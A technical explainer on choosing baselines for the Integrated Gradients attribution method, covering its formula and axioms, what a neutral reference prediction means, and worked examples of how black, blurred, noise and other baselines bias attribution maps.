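# Choosing a baseline for Integrated Gradients and reducing the information it carries

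## How Integrated Gradients works and what the baseline does

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a feature-attribution method for explaining a single output of a neural network. Given a trained network and one input, such as a photograph, a feature-attribution method returns one number for each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table). That number is the feature's attribution, the share of the output, positive or negative, that the method credits to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image classifiers, text models and a chemistry network. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call IG the most widely used of the methods that add up gradients along a path.

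IG compares the input with a second input, called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by the way people assign blame. When people say that a cause produced an effect, they have in mind what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. For photographs, it is usually an all-black image. But a network only accepts complete inputs, so we can't remove a pixel without giving it some other value, and any value might count as evidence for something.

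### Logits, softmax and predictive entropy

Most of the networks in this literature are classifiers. A classifier with C classes computes C raw scores, one per class, and these are the logits. The softmax function turns logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 5, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit of zero doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

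Predictive entropy measures how undecided the resulting probabilities are:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. For the three probabilities above it is 0.13 (with natural logarithms), against a maximum of 1.10. With 1,000 classes the maximum is about 6.9. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, used entropy to measure how much information an input holds for a model, with higher entropy meaning less information. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes, so an input can have almost no probability for "elephant" and still have very low entropy because the network is nearly certain of "microscope".

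IG explains one number at a time, F(x), which the user chooses. It is usually the score of the top class. In the 2017 definition, F lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, while *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) explains a logit. The formulas are the same in both cases, but the attributions are on different scales.

### Why a single gradient is not enough

The gradient of F contains the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ for each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. In a linear model, this rate is the feature's coefficient, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives the feature's contribution. For a neural network, multiplying each feature's partial derivative by its value therefore seems like a reasonable first attempt at an attribution.

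It fails wherever the function goes flat. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable,

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Below x = 1 the function equals x. From x = 1 upwards it stays at 1. Take the input x = 2. The output is 1, the gradient is 0, and gradient times value is 0 too, so x apparently contributed nothing. Yet raising x from 0 is what took the output from 0 to 1.

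Saturation occurs in an image classifier when a picture contains ample evidence for a class. More of the same evidence hardly changes the score, so the gradient at the picture is close to zero for the pixels that mattered. A map of gradients can then show irrelevant detail instead.

### The formula

IG gets round saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

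IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, the points along the line are the photograph at increasing brightness. The integral is the average of feature i's partial derivative along that line, and the factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is how far the feature moves. Multiplying the two gives an amount of change, which is what an attribution should be. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so its attribution is exactly zero however steep the gradient.

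For the one-variable network with input 2 and baseline 0, the distance is 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is 1/2. IG therefore gives x an attribution of 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole output, as it should be.

Real networks have no such convenient integral, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

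On the toy network, this sum equals 1 − 1/m when the number of steps, m, is odd. With one step it is 0, because the gradient is evaluated only at the input, where it is zero. With three steps it is 0.67, and with 21 it is 0.95.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a highly nonlinear translation model took 100 to 1,000. Saturation partly explains why so many steps are needed. According to Martino and Tschiatschek, the output often changes quickly early on the path and then levels off, so a narrow stretch supplies the useful gradients and most of the later steps add little but noise. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Martino and Tschiatschek measured about 15 seconds per image for 300 steps on the image classifier ResNet-152, using an H100 processor.

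### Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance

The main attraction of IG is a set of properties that one can prove. The most useful is completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give a short proof. The output along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x is g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), so g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the derivative g′(α) is the sum over all features of ∂F/∂xᵢ times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which feature i changes with α. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0). Integrating the sum term by term gives IGᵢ(x) for each feature i.

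The theorem applies to ReLU networks despite their kinks, because it only needs F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives completeness from the general theorem for line integrals, in which the total depends only on the endpoints. A curved path between the same endpoints therefore gives the same total, but generally divides it differently among the features.

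Completeness can also be used to check the numerical approximation of the integral. If the attributions do not add up to F(x) − F(x′), the approximation uses too few steps.

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates sensitivity at x = 2 in the toy network. Sundararajan and colleagues derived sensitivity for IG directly from completeness, but this skips a step. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so some other method could satisfy it while crediting the entire difference to a feature that never changed. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) supplies the missing step. In IG, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every unchanged feature, so the whole difference must be attributed to the changed one.

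Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions, however differently their builders wired them. Consider

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks give the same output for every input. At x = (3, 1) both output 1, and with a baseline of (0, 0) IG attributes 1.5 to the first feature and −0.5 to the second for both. The second attribution is negative because raising x₂ lowers the output. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass contributions back through the layers using their own rules, give different attributions for the two networks. IG cannot, because it uses only the gradients of the network's overall function.

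All of this holds for any baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. The theory therefore determines the path but leaves the baseline x′ open. Economists use the same formula to divide the cost of a project among its users, and their obvious reference point is zero demand from everyone, but a photograph has no equally obvious zero.

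### How the attribution changes with the baseline

In the earlier example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, changing only the baseline changes the attribution of x. A baseline of 0 gives 1, and a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5. With a baseline of 1.5, IG gives 0.5 × 0 = 0, because the function is flat from 1.5 to 2 and every gradient on the path is zero.

All of these results are correct. Moving x from 1.5 to 2 does not change the output. But someone who used a baseline of 1.5 to find out whether the network relies on x would wrongly conclude that it doesn't. Saturation has in effect returned, because a path that starts on the plateau never crosses the slope. The completeness check would not reveal the problem, since F(2) − F(1.5) and the attribution are both 0. The check can detect too few steps, but not a bad baseline.

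With more than one feature, the baseline also affects how IG divides the attribution among them, even when the total stays the same. Sarpong and Commey give the example F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. Both baselines have an output of 0, so both sets of attributions sum to 1. The first feature gets 0 in the second case because it has the same value in the baseline and the input, so it doesn't change along the path between them.

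### The two conditions of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues give two conditions for a baseline. The first is that its score is near zero, F(x′) ≈ 0. By completeness, the attributions then add up to approximately F(x), so we can describe them as dividing the output among the features without mentioning the baseline. In the one-variable example, this condition rules out 1.5, where the score is 1, and allows 0. They report that the black image meets the condition for image models.

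The second condition is that the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal". They added it because a near-zero score is too easy to get. Their example starts from a photograph of a microscope and applies a tiny adversarial perturbation, designed to bring the score for "elephant" to zero. This image meets the first condition as a baseline for explaining an elephant photograph, but it still shows a microscope. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is non-zero wherever the two pictures differ, so pixels along the microscope's outline can receive positive or negative attribution for "elephant" even though the elephant photograph has nothing of interest there. The resulting map mixes properties of the input with properties of the baseline, and the reader cannot tell them apart.

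The problem exists even without the perturbation, since an ordinary photograph of a microscope presumably also scores near zero for "elephant". The same problem appears in the product example, where (1, 0) scores zero and would meet the first condition even though it fully contains one of the two features.

Running the network once on a baseline shows whether it meets the first condition. For the second, the 2017 paper gives examples but no way to measure it. One example is a black image, which qualifies because it shows no object. An image of pure noise also qualifies, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges. However, the colour black can itself be evidence. For text, the paper recommends replacing each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. No actual word corresponds to that vector, but it is meant to represent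 unimportance because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. This justification relies on how training affects the network's numbers, whereas the one for images relies on what a person would call an empty picture.

Later definitions keep both conditions. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative reference to which the model assigns a near-zero score, and again gives the black image as an example. Three years earlier, Tan had objected that there was no quantitative measure for an input without information, which is why the choice of baseline stayed ambiguous.

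### Deletion and insertion tests

To compare the attributions from different baselines, researchers mostly use two tests that *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined for images. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, starting with the most important, and records the probability of the predicted class. The score is the area under the curve of this probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell sharply early on and the top-ranked pixels did support the prediction. The insertion test starts from an image without the content and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Removing a pixel means giving it some other value, and that value affects the result. *RISE* used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion, because an oval patch restored to a plain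 canvas may itself look like a balloon to the classifier. Martino and Tschiatschek use a blurred copy in both tests and rank pixels by the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign. Some variants record the logit instead of the probability, and Tan records the predictive entropy, which should rise as information disappears. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers removed and ranked pixels in the same way and recorded the same quantity.

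## Deciding what "no information" should mean

The 2017 definition gives no way to measure an absence of signal, and leaving the baseline out doesn't avoid the problem. Sarpong and Commey point out that every method that splits an output into a sum of feature contributions compares the input with some reference, even if the user never picked one. For example, Cui and Fan (2026) show in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that multiplying each gradient by the feature's value, with no explicit baseline, amounts to IG with a single step and a baseline of zeros. So someone has to decide what "no information" means, and the answer depends on whether it is defined relative to a person, a dataset or a model.

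### Uninformative to people, to the data or to the model

Tan sorts the existing baselines by this criterion. Black images, zeros and random noise are uninformative to people, but they can still be informative to the network. Tan's counterexample is a classifier that separates black images from white ones. An all-black image is a perfect example of one of its classes.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give a medical example in which zero doesn't mean "no information". Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, so 0 is a poor way to represent a missing reading. If a patient did have a value of 0, IG with a baseline of zeros would give blood sugar an attribution of exactly 0, because the feature doesn't change along the path. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025)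 argue in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* that averaged and blurred baselines, like constant ones, introduce assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that depart from the model's behaviour.

A baseline that is uninformative to the data represents the dataset as a whole, as the average of the training images does. However, the model's output for the average input may differ from its average output. *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, a working paper by Hentschel (2026), uses the regression function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The output at the average input, (0, 0), is 1, while the average output is 2, so a baseline at the average input starts one unit below the average prediction.

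Tan also objects that a data-side baseline takes a position in an unresolved dispute over whether an explanation should be true to the data or to the model. The two can differ when features are correlated. If two columns of a table nearly always move together, both are informative in the data, even if the model uses only one of them.

An input is uninformative to the model only if it leaves the model's prediction neutral. In 2022, Tan found hardly any baselines of this kind and proposed one, an input optimised to maximise predictive entropy. This sense of "uninformative" seems the right one to start from, since IG explains the model and not the picture. But it requires deciding which prediction is neutral, and a neutral prediction rules out only some of the information a baseline can carry.

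### What a baseline can carry

A baseline can contain evidence for a class, meaning anything that pushes the model's scores towards that class. Running the model on the baseline often reveals this evidence. When Cui and Fan gave an all-black image to DETR, a model that finds objects and draws boxes around them, it still produced boxes and class scores.

A baseline can also contain content from the input. For example, the maximum-distance baseline, which Sturmfels and colleagues describe as the valid image farthest from the input, sets each colour value to the end of its range farther from the original value. The result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, with the object's outline still visible. Tan rejects this baseline for that reason, and Sturmfels and colleagues agree that it no longer represents a lack of information.

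Some researchers deliberately copy most of the input into the baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical images, defines a "perfect counterfactual baseline" for a patient's image as one that has a neutral prediction and equals the original in every feature except a minimal set S that causes the original's prediction. For a scan with a tumour, this would be roughly the same patient's scan without the tumour. IG gives zero to every feature outside S, so the whole difference in output is attributed to S. Copying the other features does no harm if S contains every cause. But if the optimisation or generative model that makes the baseline leaves a cause unchanged, that cause also gets zero.

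Finally, a search that follows gradients towards a target prediction may leave fine-grained texture in the baseline that occurs in neither the input nor the training data. In FRInGe, Martino and Tschiatschek penalise high-frequency variation both in each update and in the image itself. Any texture that remains enters the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ and can show up in the attribution map.

Predictive entropy can't be used to detect content copied from the input or patterns added by the optimiser. The model may assign exactly equal probabilities to all classes even when the baseline is a lightly edited copy of the input, or contains texture that the optimiser added to raise the entropy.

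### Which prediction is neutral?

Sundararajan and colleagues describe the black image as an input where the prediction is neutral, and they also recommend a baseline with a score near zero. These criteria nearly agree when there are 1,000 classes, since equal probabilities give each class 0.001, but they conflict when there are two, because a probability near zero for one class means a probability near one for the other.

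In regression, an output of zero can be absurd. Hentschel fits a model to the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa, so an output of zero corresponds to a price of one dollar. The mean log price in the training data is 12.014, or about $165,000.

Tan treats equal class probabilities as neutral, as do Martino and Tschiatschek, because they express no preference among the classes. Tan also argues that if a baseline holds no information, no other valid input should hold less. The usual "empty" replacement values fail this test if information is measured by the score of the class being explained. On a digit classifier, Tan used 1,000 steps of gradient descent to find many valid inputs with lower scores, whether the score was a logit or a probability. Entropy can't exceed log C for C classes, and equal probabilities reach that maximum, so no input can have higher entropy than a baseline that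 produces them. This makes equal probabilities the natural extreme if entropy is the measure, but it doesn't show that entropy is the right measure. Martino and Tschiatschek are more cautious and call the notion of "no evidence" problem-dependent.

Hentschel proposes the best constant prediction instead. Imagine a model that has to give the same answer in every case because it cannot see any features. With squared error as the loss, its best answer is the average outcome. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, a constant vector of probabilities q has an expected loss of

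−Σₖ πₖ log qₖ

where πₖ is the frequency of class k. The loss is lowest when q = π, so the best constant answer is the class frequencies. On this view, a neutral prediction is what remains when the model knows the task but nothing about the case.

When all classes are equally common, the neutral prediction gives them equal probabilities. Otherwise it depends on the dataset, so rebalancing the classes before training changes it. The neutral prediction also depends on the loss. With absolute error, the best constant prediction is the median outcome, which can be far from the mean for skewed quantities such as incomes.

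### A two-class example

In a made-up example, a model screens for a disease that 10% of patients have, and it gives one scan a 30% probability of disease. The log-odds of disease, log(p/(1 − p)), are the difference between the two classes' logits, which is −0.847 for this scan. The table shows the total that IG would divide among the pixels for each of three possible references. Entropy is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

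| Reference | Probability of disease | Entropy | Log-odds | Total for the 30% scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero score | 0.1% | 0.008 | −6.907 | +6.060 |
| Class frequencies | 10% | 0.325 | −2.197 | +1.350 |
| Equal probabilities | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | −0.847 |

The class frequencies and equal probabilities differ by 2.197 in log-odds, which is enough here to reverse the sign of the total. The scan's features on balance count against disease relative to equal probabilities, but in favour of it relative to the class frequencies. Both are true because this patient is three times as likely to be ill as the average patient and still more likely to be healthy than ill. The sign reverses for every scan with a predicted probability between 10% and 50%. For a scan at exactly 50%, the total is zero relative to equal probabilities and 2.197 relative to the class frequencies.

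The near-zero score has a different defect, because the total attribution has no upper limit on the log-odds scale. Lowering the reference's probability from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the total from 6.060 to 8.363, so "near zero" is too vague without a specific probability. If F is a probability, the problem disappears because both references give a total of about 0.3.

Hentschel centres the logits by subtracting their mean from each one, which removes the arbitrary constant that softmax ignores. For two classes, a centred logit is half the log-odds, so the gap of 2.197 becomes 1.099. When the probabilities are equal, every class has a centred logit of zero. A "zero score" therefore means equal probabilities only on this scale, and only if every class scores zero.

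### Why entropy is not information

Tan treats the information in an input as roughly the inverse of its predictive entropy. This measure can only rank inputs, because the inverse never reaches zero. With two classes, its lowest value is 1/0.693, or 1.44, when the probabilities are equal.

In the screening example, even the ranking is doubtful. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate. A scan with no bearing on the disease leaves its probability at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. To raise the odds to 1 to 1, a scan must contain evidence that is nine times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. The logarithm of nine is 2.197, the gap in the table. The input with the highest possible entropy therefore contains considerable evidence for the rare class, while an input with no evidence either way would have an entropy of only 0.325.

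Entropy also depends on the model as much as on the input. A classifier that has learned nothing and always outputs 50% has maximum entropy on every scan, however much information the scan contains. An input with strong evidence for several classes can also produce high entropy, because the evidence cancels out.

It still helps to check the prediction's entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. If a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes assigns nearly all the probability to one of them when given a supposedly blank image, that image carries information for the classifier. When some classes are more common than others, it makes more sense to compare the prediction with the class frequencies than to maximize its entropy.

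### Fixing the input and accepting the output

Even when the neutral prediction is agreed, many inputs may produce it. In Hentschel's regression, the points (0, 1) and (1, 2) both have the neutral output of 2. For the input (3, 0), whose output is 4, IG attributes 3 to the first feature and −1 to the second if the baseline is (0, 1), but 4 and −2 if it is (1, 2). Both pairs total 2, and the neutral prediction gives no reason to prefer either one.

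Cui and Fan argue that one should start by choosing the baseline input, because finding an input that produces a chosen output of a deep network is almost impossible, while running the network on a chosen input is easy. They therefore set the baseline image to all zeros and accept whatever output the network gives as the baseline output. They argue that people describe a picture relative to a black one, since pixel values start at zero, just as we measure speed relative to the road without saying so.

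Cui and Fan consider the near-zero rule of 2017 a mistake that is easy to miss in classifiers, because softmax pushes most class probabilities towards zero and a black image easily passes. Box coordinates don't go through a softmax. If a black image produces a box whose left edge is at pixel 200, and a photograph produces one at pixel 350, IG from black explains the difference of 150 pixels. They accept this as long as the reader knows it is a difference. On the same condition, they allow any image as the baseline, but they use an all-zeros baseline to explain an input on its own.

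They are right that completeness doesn't require a neutral output, and their objection to the near-zero rule holds for coordinates. A left edge at zero places the object against the border of the picture, so zero there doesn't mean that information is absent. But the claim that one can't work back from the output to an input is too strong. Tan searches for suitable inputs by optimisation, as do Martino and Tschiatschek, and Hentschel gives weight to training examples whose predictions are already close to neutral. Martino and Tschiatschek note, though, that FRInGe may stop before it reaches equal probabilities, in which case the attributions are complete only relative to the point it reached.

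The case for zeros is weaker. Zero is black only if the software leaves the pixel values unchanged. Tan rescaled the MNIST digits to run from −0.42 to 2.82, as is common before training, and on that scale zero is a dark grey about 13% of the way from black to white. The blood-sugar example shows that zeros can also be a problem outside images.

Some experimental evidence also counts against zeros. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines for IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18, using DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score. A zero image scored 0.156, below an image of the mean colour (0.272) and a blurred copy (0.304). Cui and Fan would not accept this comparison, because they reject tests that remove pixels and so destroy the relations between them. They prefer the completeness check, but any baseline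 passes it with enough steps, so it can't support zeros over any other baseline.

### Why this rather than what?

Much of this disagreement goes away once the user says what the prediction should be compared with. Hentschel does not call the black image wrong. It can be used to measure how the prediction changes relative to having no image signal, whereas a neutral reference helps explain why the model gave this prediction and not the uninformed one. On 540 small images of digits, attributions from a black baseline typically shared only two or three of their top five pixels with those from Hentschel's neutral reference. Hentschel makes the same argument about Shapley values, a related way of dividing an output among features, in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026).

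In the screening example, a doctor who asks why this patient's risk is above average needs the class frequencies as the reference. A doctor who asks why the model gives a higher probability to "healthy" than to "ill" needs equal probabilities. A radiologist who asks what would have to be absent from this scan for the finding to go away needs something like the counterfactual copy, which should keep the patient's anatomy. Martino and Tschiatschek also mention narrower contrasts, such as a prediction that favours one chosen rival class, or a tie between two classes.

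Some questions compare an input with a group of real cases. If an applicant asks why the bank's model rejected a loan application when it accepted others, Hentschel's reference is the set of accepted applications. For a newborn girl's predicted adult height, the reference can be other girls, with their average prediction as the neutral value. Both references carry information (that the applications were accepted, or that the children are girls), but the question holds that information fixed. Each accepted application, used as a baseline, would divide the difference in predictions among the features differently, so Hentschel averages the attributions over the group.

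## Standard baselines and the information they carry

Many users of IG never pick a comparison group or a neutral prediction, and instead use a baseline that takes one line of code and no knowledge of the model, such as a single colour, a blurred copy of the input or random noise. A baseline of zeros takes even less effort because it is often the default. In Alibi, an open-source explanation library, every baseline value is 0 unless the user supplies another, according to Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* documentation. The code released with *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* has the same default, and Sarpong and Commey report it for many other implementations.

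Seldon also warns that this default can mislead. For example, if a classifier separates day photographs from night photographs, IG with a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution, although they are probably the main evidence for "night".

### Why a black baseline cannot credit black pixels

The cause is the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the IG formula. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the baseline is black, this factor is just xᵢ, so a black pixel gets zero attribution. A dark grey pixel with a value of 0.02 needs an average gradient 40 times as steep as that of a pixel with a value of 0.8 to get the same attribution. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) points out that, for any method with a straight path, attribution shrinks to zero as the difference between input and baseline does.

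The rule applies separately to each colour channel of a photograph. A pure red pixel has the values (1, 0, 0), so with a black baseline only its red channel can receive attribution. Even if the model recognises a ripe tomato partly by the lack of green, IG assigns zero attribution to that pixel's green channel.

Because of completeness, any credit that a black pixel would have had goes to other pixels. A made-up detector with two pixels shows how. It looks for a black pixel on the left of a white one:

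F(x₁, x₂) = x₂(1 − x₁)

For the input (0, 1), the output is 1. Both pixels are necessary, since switching either one to the other colour changes the output to 0. The table shows the attribution IG gives each pixel for four baselines.

| Baseline | Values | F(x′) | Black pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
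| Maximum distance | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients assigns all the attribution to the white pixel when the baseline is black, and to the black pixel when the baseline is white. The model's output is exactly 0 for both baselines, so the 2017 rule that a baseline's output should be near zero gives no reason to prefer either one.

This criticism became widely known through *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, in which Sturmfels and colleagues ran IG on ImageNet photographs with the Inception V4 classifier. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale, and the map for a goldfinch highlighted the green background. Any constant-colour baseline leaves out the pixels that match it. In an interactive figure, the reader picks a colour from a photograph to use as the baseline, and the pixels of that colour drop out of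 the map, even when they belong to the main object.

Sturmfels and colleagues say that IG's inventors had already acknowledged the effect. They describe it as central to what a baseline is, because nobody wants a method to highlight missing features. That defence works only if the baseline colour always represents a missing feature. With a black baseline, it fails for a photograph of a killer whale, where black pixels are also part of the animal.

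### Single colours

A white baseline sets every pixel value to its maximum. Using it means treating a white image as empty, which is reasonable for scanned pages with black ink on white paper. MNIST digits are white on black, so with this baseline the strokes would get no attribution and only the background could receive any. A polar bear's white fur would also get little or no attribution, as the killer whale's black skin did with the black baseline.

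A mean baseline fills the whole image with the average of each colour channel over the training images. This assumes that a missing pixel has its typical value. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean for ImageNet is a uniform grey. It is close to the centre of the data but highly atypical, since hardly any photograph is plain grey. Black and white pixels both differ from this baseline by about half the pixel range, so both can receive attribution, but grey pixels receive little or none. A grey object, such as an elephant or a wet road, may therefore be nearly invisible in the attribution map.

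Some users take the pixel-by-pixel average of the training images as the baseline. This makes little difference when the photographs are varied, but a lot when they are aligned. For example, the average of many centred faces is a blurry face, and a face detector may well respond to it.

The colour of an all-zeros baseline depends on the preprocessing. On Tan's rescaled digits, zero was a dark grey. Preprocessing for ImageNet classifiers commonly subtracts the mean colour from each image, and a tensor of zeros supplied after this step represents the mean colour. A software package's default baseline of zeros can therefore be a black image for one model and a grey one for another.

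### Blurred copies

A blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, usually with weights from a Gaussian curve of width σ. It represents missing information as a loss of detail. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from a method by Fong and Vedaldi, who deleted parts of an image by blurring them.

Blurring preserves the image's colours and large shapes to a degree that depends on σ. As σ approaches zero, the baseline becomes the input itself and every attribution goes to zero. With a very large σ, the baseline becomes a single colour, roughly the average of the image. In between, the classifier may still recognise the object. Choi and colleagues note that models trained on blurred or recoloured images can be as confident about a blurred baseline as about the original, or more confident. The IG attributions would then sum to zero or less.

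Even when the model no longer recognises the blurred copy, the map is biased towards edges and fine texture. For example, blurring a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 by replacing each with the average of itself and its two neighbours (with more zeros beyond the ends) gives 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0. The factors xᵢ − x′ᵢ are then 0, −1/3, 2/3, −1/3, 0, with the largest at the isolated bright pixel. In the middle of a wide patch of one colour, the average equals the original value, so the factor is zero. The killer whale's broad black flank, apart from its outline, would therefore be missing from this map too, as would the middle of a large white patch.

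### Random noise

A uniform noise baseline is an image with every value drawn at random from the valid range. This assumes that a missing pixel could have had any value, independently of its neighbours. The noise contains no object from the input, but a single draw can hide pixels by chance. If a pixel's value is well inside the range from 0 to 1, the baseline falls within 0.05 of it 10% of the time. In a 224 × 224 image, that leaves about 5,000 values in each colour channel with an input-minus-baseline factor close to zero. These gaps appear as speckle in the attribution map, and their positions change with each draw.

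The uniform baseline also has a milder colour preference. The average distance between a pixel value x and a uniform draw from [0, 1] is (x² + (1 − x)²)/2, which is 0.5 for black or white and 0.25 for mid-grey. All else equal, mid-grey pixels get attributions half as large as black or white ones.

A Gaussian noise baseline is the input plus random noise with standard deviation σ, cut off at the ends of the valid range. With a small σ, this is a grainy copy of the photograph, with nearly all its content. The larger σ is, the closer the result comes to uniform noise. Before the cut-off, x′ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise, so

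xᵢ − x′ᵢ = −εᵢ

The factor is random noise, unrelated to the pixel's value. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a second draw could change a pixel from evidence for the class to evidence against it. The usual remedy is to average over many draws.

### The maximum-distance baseline

The maximum-distance baseline, the high-contrast negative described earlier, avoids the zero factor because every value differs from the input's by at least half the range. However, it keeps the object's outline and can give nearly identical pixels opposite attributions. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.49 gets a baseline of 1 and a factor of −0.51, while its neighbour at 0.51 gets a baseline of 0 and a factor of +0.51. If their average gradients are the same, their attributions are equal and opposite. A smooth grey surface could therefore break up into positive and negative patches that reflect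 nothing in the model. Maps of absolute values, which Sturmfels and colleagues plotted, would hide this.

### Colour, texture and frequency biases

Choi and colleagues trace the biases of fixed baselines to an implicit assumption that features like those in the baseline are unimportant. They tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with standard kinds of damage, matching the kind of damage to the baseline.

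On photographs with altered brightness or colour saturation, IG from a black baseline missed dark parts of objects, including a boat's hull and the top of a boot. On photographs that were already out of focus, IG from a blurred baseline produced overly smooth maps without meaningful features. Blurring a blurred picture changes little, so the input-minus-baseline factors are small everywhere. On photographs with added noise, IG from a noise baseline gave very different scores to adjacent pixels of the same object.

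The evidence consists of example maps, so we can't tell from it how large the biases are on average. But for colour and blur, the effect follows from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the maps mainly show that it is large enough to see. Choi and colleagues conclude that no fixed rule for choosing a baseline suits every model and image, and instead optimise a baseline for each input.

### The input-shift test

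Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a test of whether attributions depend on an arbitrary choice in how the data are stored. Add a fixed pattern m to every input, and build a second network that cancels it, by changing the biases in the first layer:

F₂(x + m) = F₁(x)

The two networks give the same prediction for every picture, so their attributions should also match. If IG uses the baseline b for the second network, the points on its path are b + α(x + m − b). At each of them, F₂ has the same output and gradient as F₁ has at (b − m) + α(x − (b − m)), which is on the straight line from b − m to x. The factor that multiplies the gradient, xᵢ + mᵢ − bᵢ, is also the same for both. Using b with the shifted data therefore gives the same attributions as using b − m with the original network. In general, the attributions stay the same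 after the shift only if the baseline also shifts by m.

A baseline fixed at zero fails when the data are shifted, because it doesn't shift with them. For example, if F₁(x) = 2x, an input of 0.3 has an attribution of 0.6 from a black baseline of 0. If we add 1 to all the data, the equivalent network is F₂(z) = 2z − 2, the input becomes 1.3 and black becomes 1. The attribution from black is still 2 × (1.3 − 1) = 0.6, but the attribution from zero is 2 × 1.3 = 2.6.

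When every pixel shifts by the same amount, a black baseline passes if black means the lowest value in the shifted data, and a white baseline passes if white means the highest. The mean passes if the user recomputes it from the shifted data. A blurred copy also passes, because blurring averages pixels, and adding 1 to every pixel adds 1 to their average. The maximum-distance baseline passes if its valid range shifts by the same amount as the pixels.

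A non-uniform shift adds different amounts to different pixels. Suppose F₁(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0.3, 0.3), so a black baseline gives each pixel an attribution of 0.3. If the shift adds 1 to the first pixel only, the new input is (1.3, 0.3). The lowest value across the shifted data is still 0, so the black baseline is still (0, 0), and the attributions become 1.3 and 0.3. To recover the original attributions, the baseline would have to be (1, 0), which isn't a single colour. No constant-colour baseline can pass, since a constant image plus a pattern isn't constant. Blurring also fails because it smooths out the pattern. In both cases, part of the pattern ends up in the attribution map even though it has no effect on any prediction.

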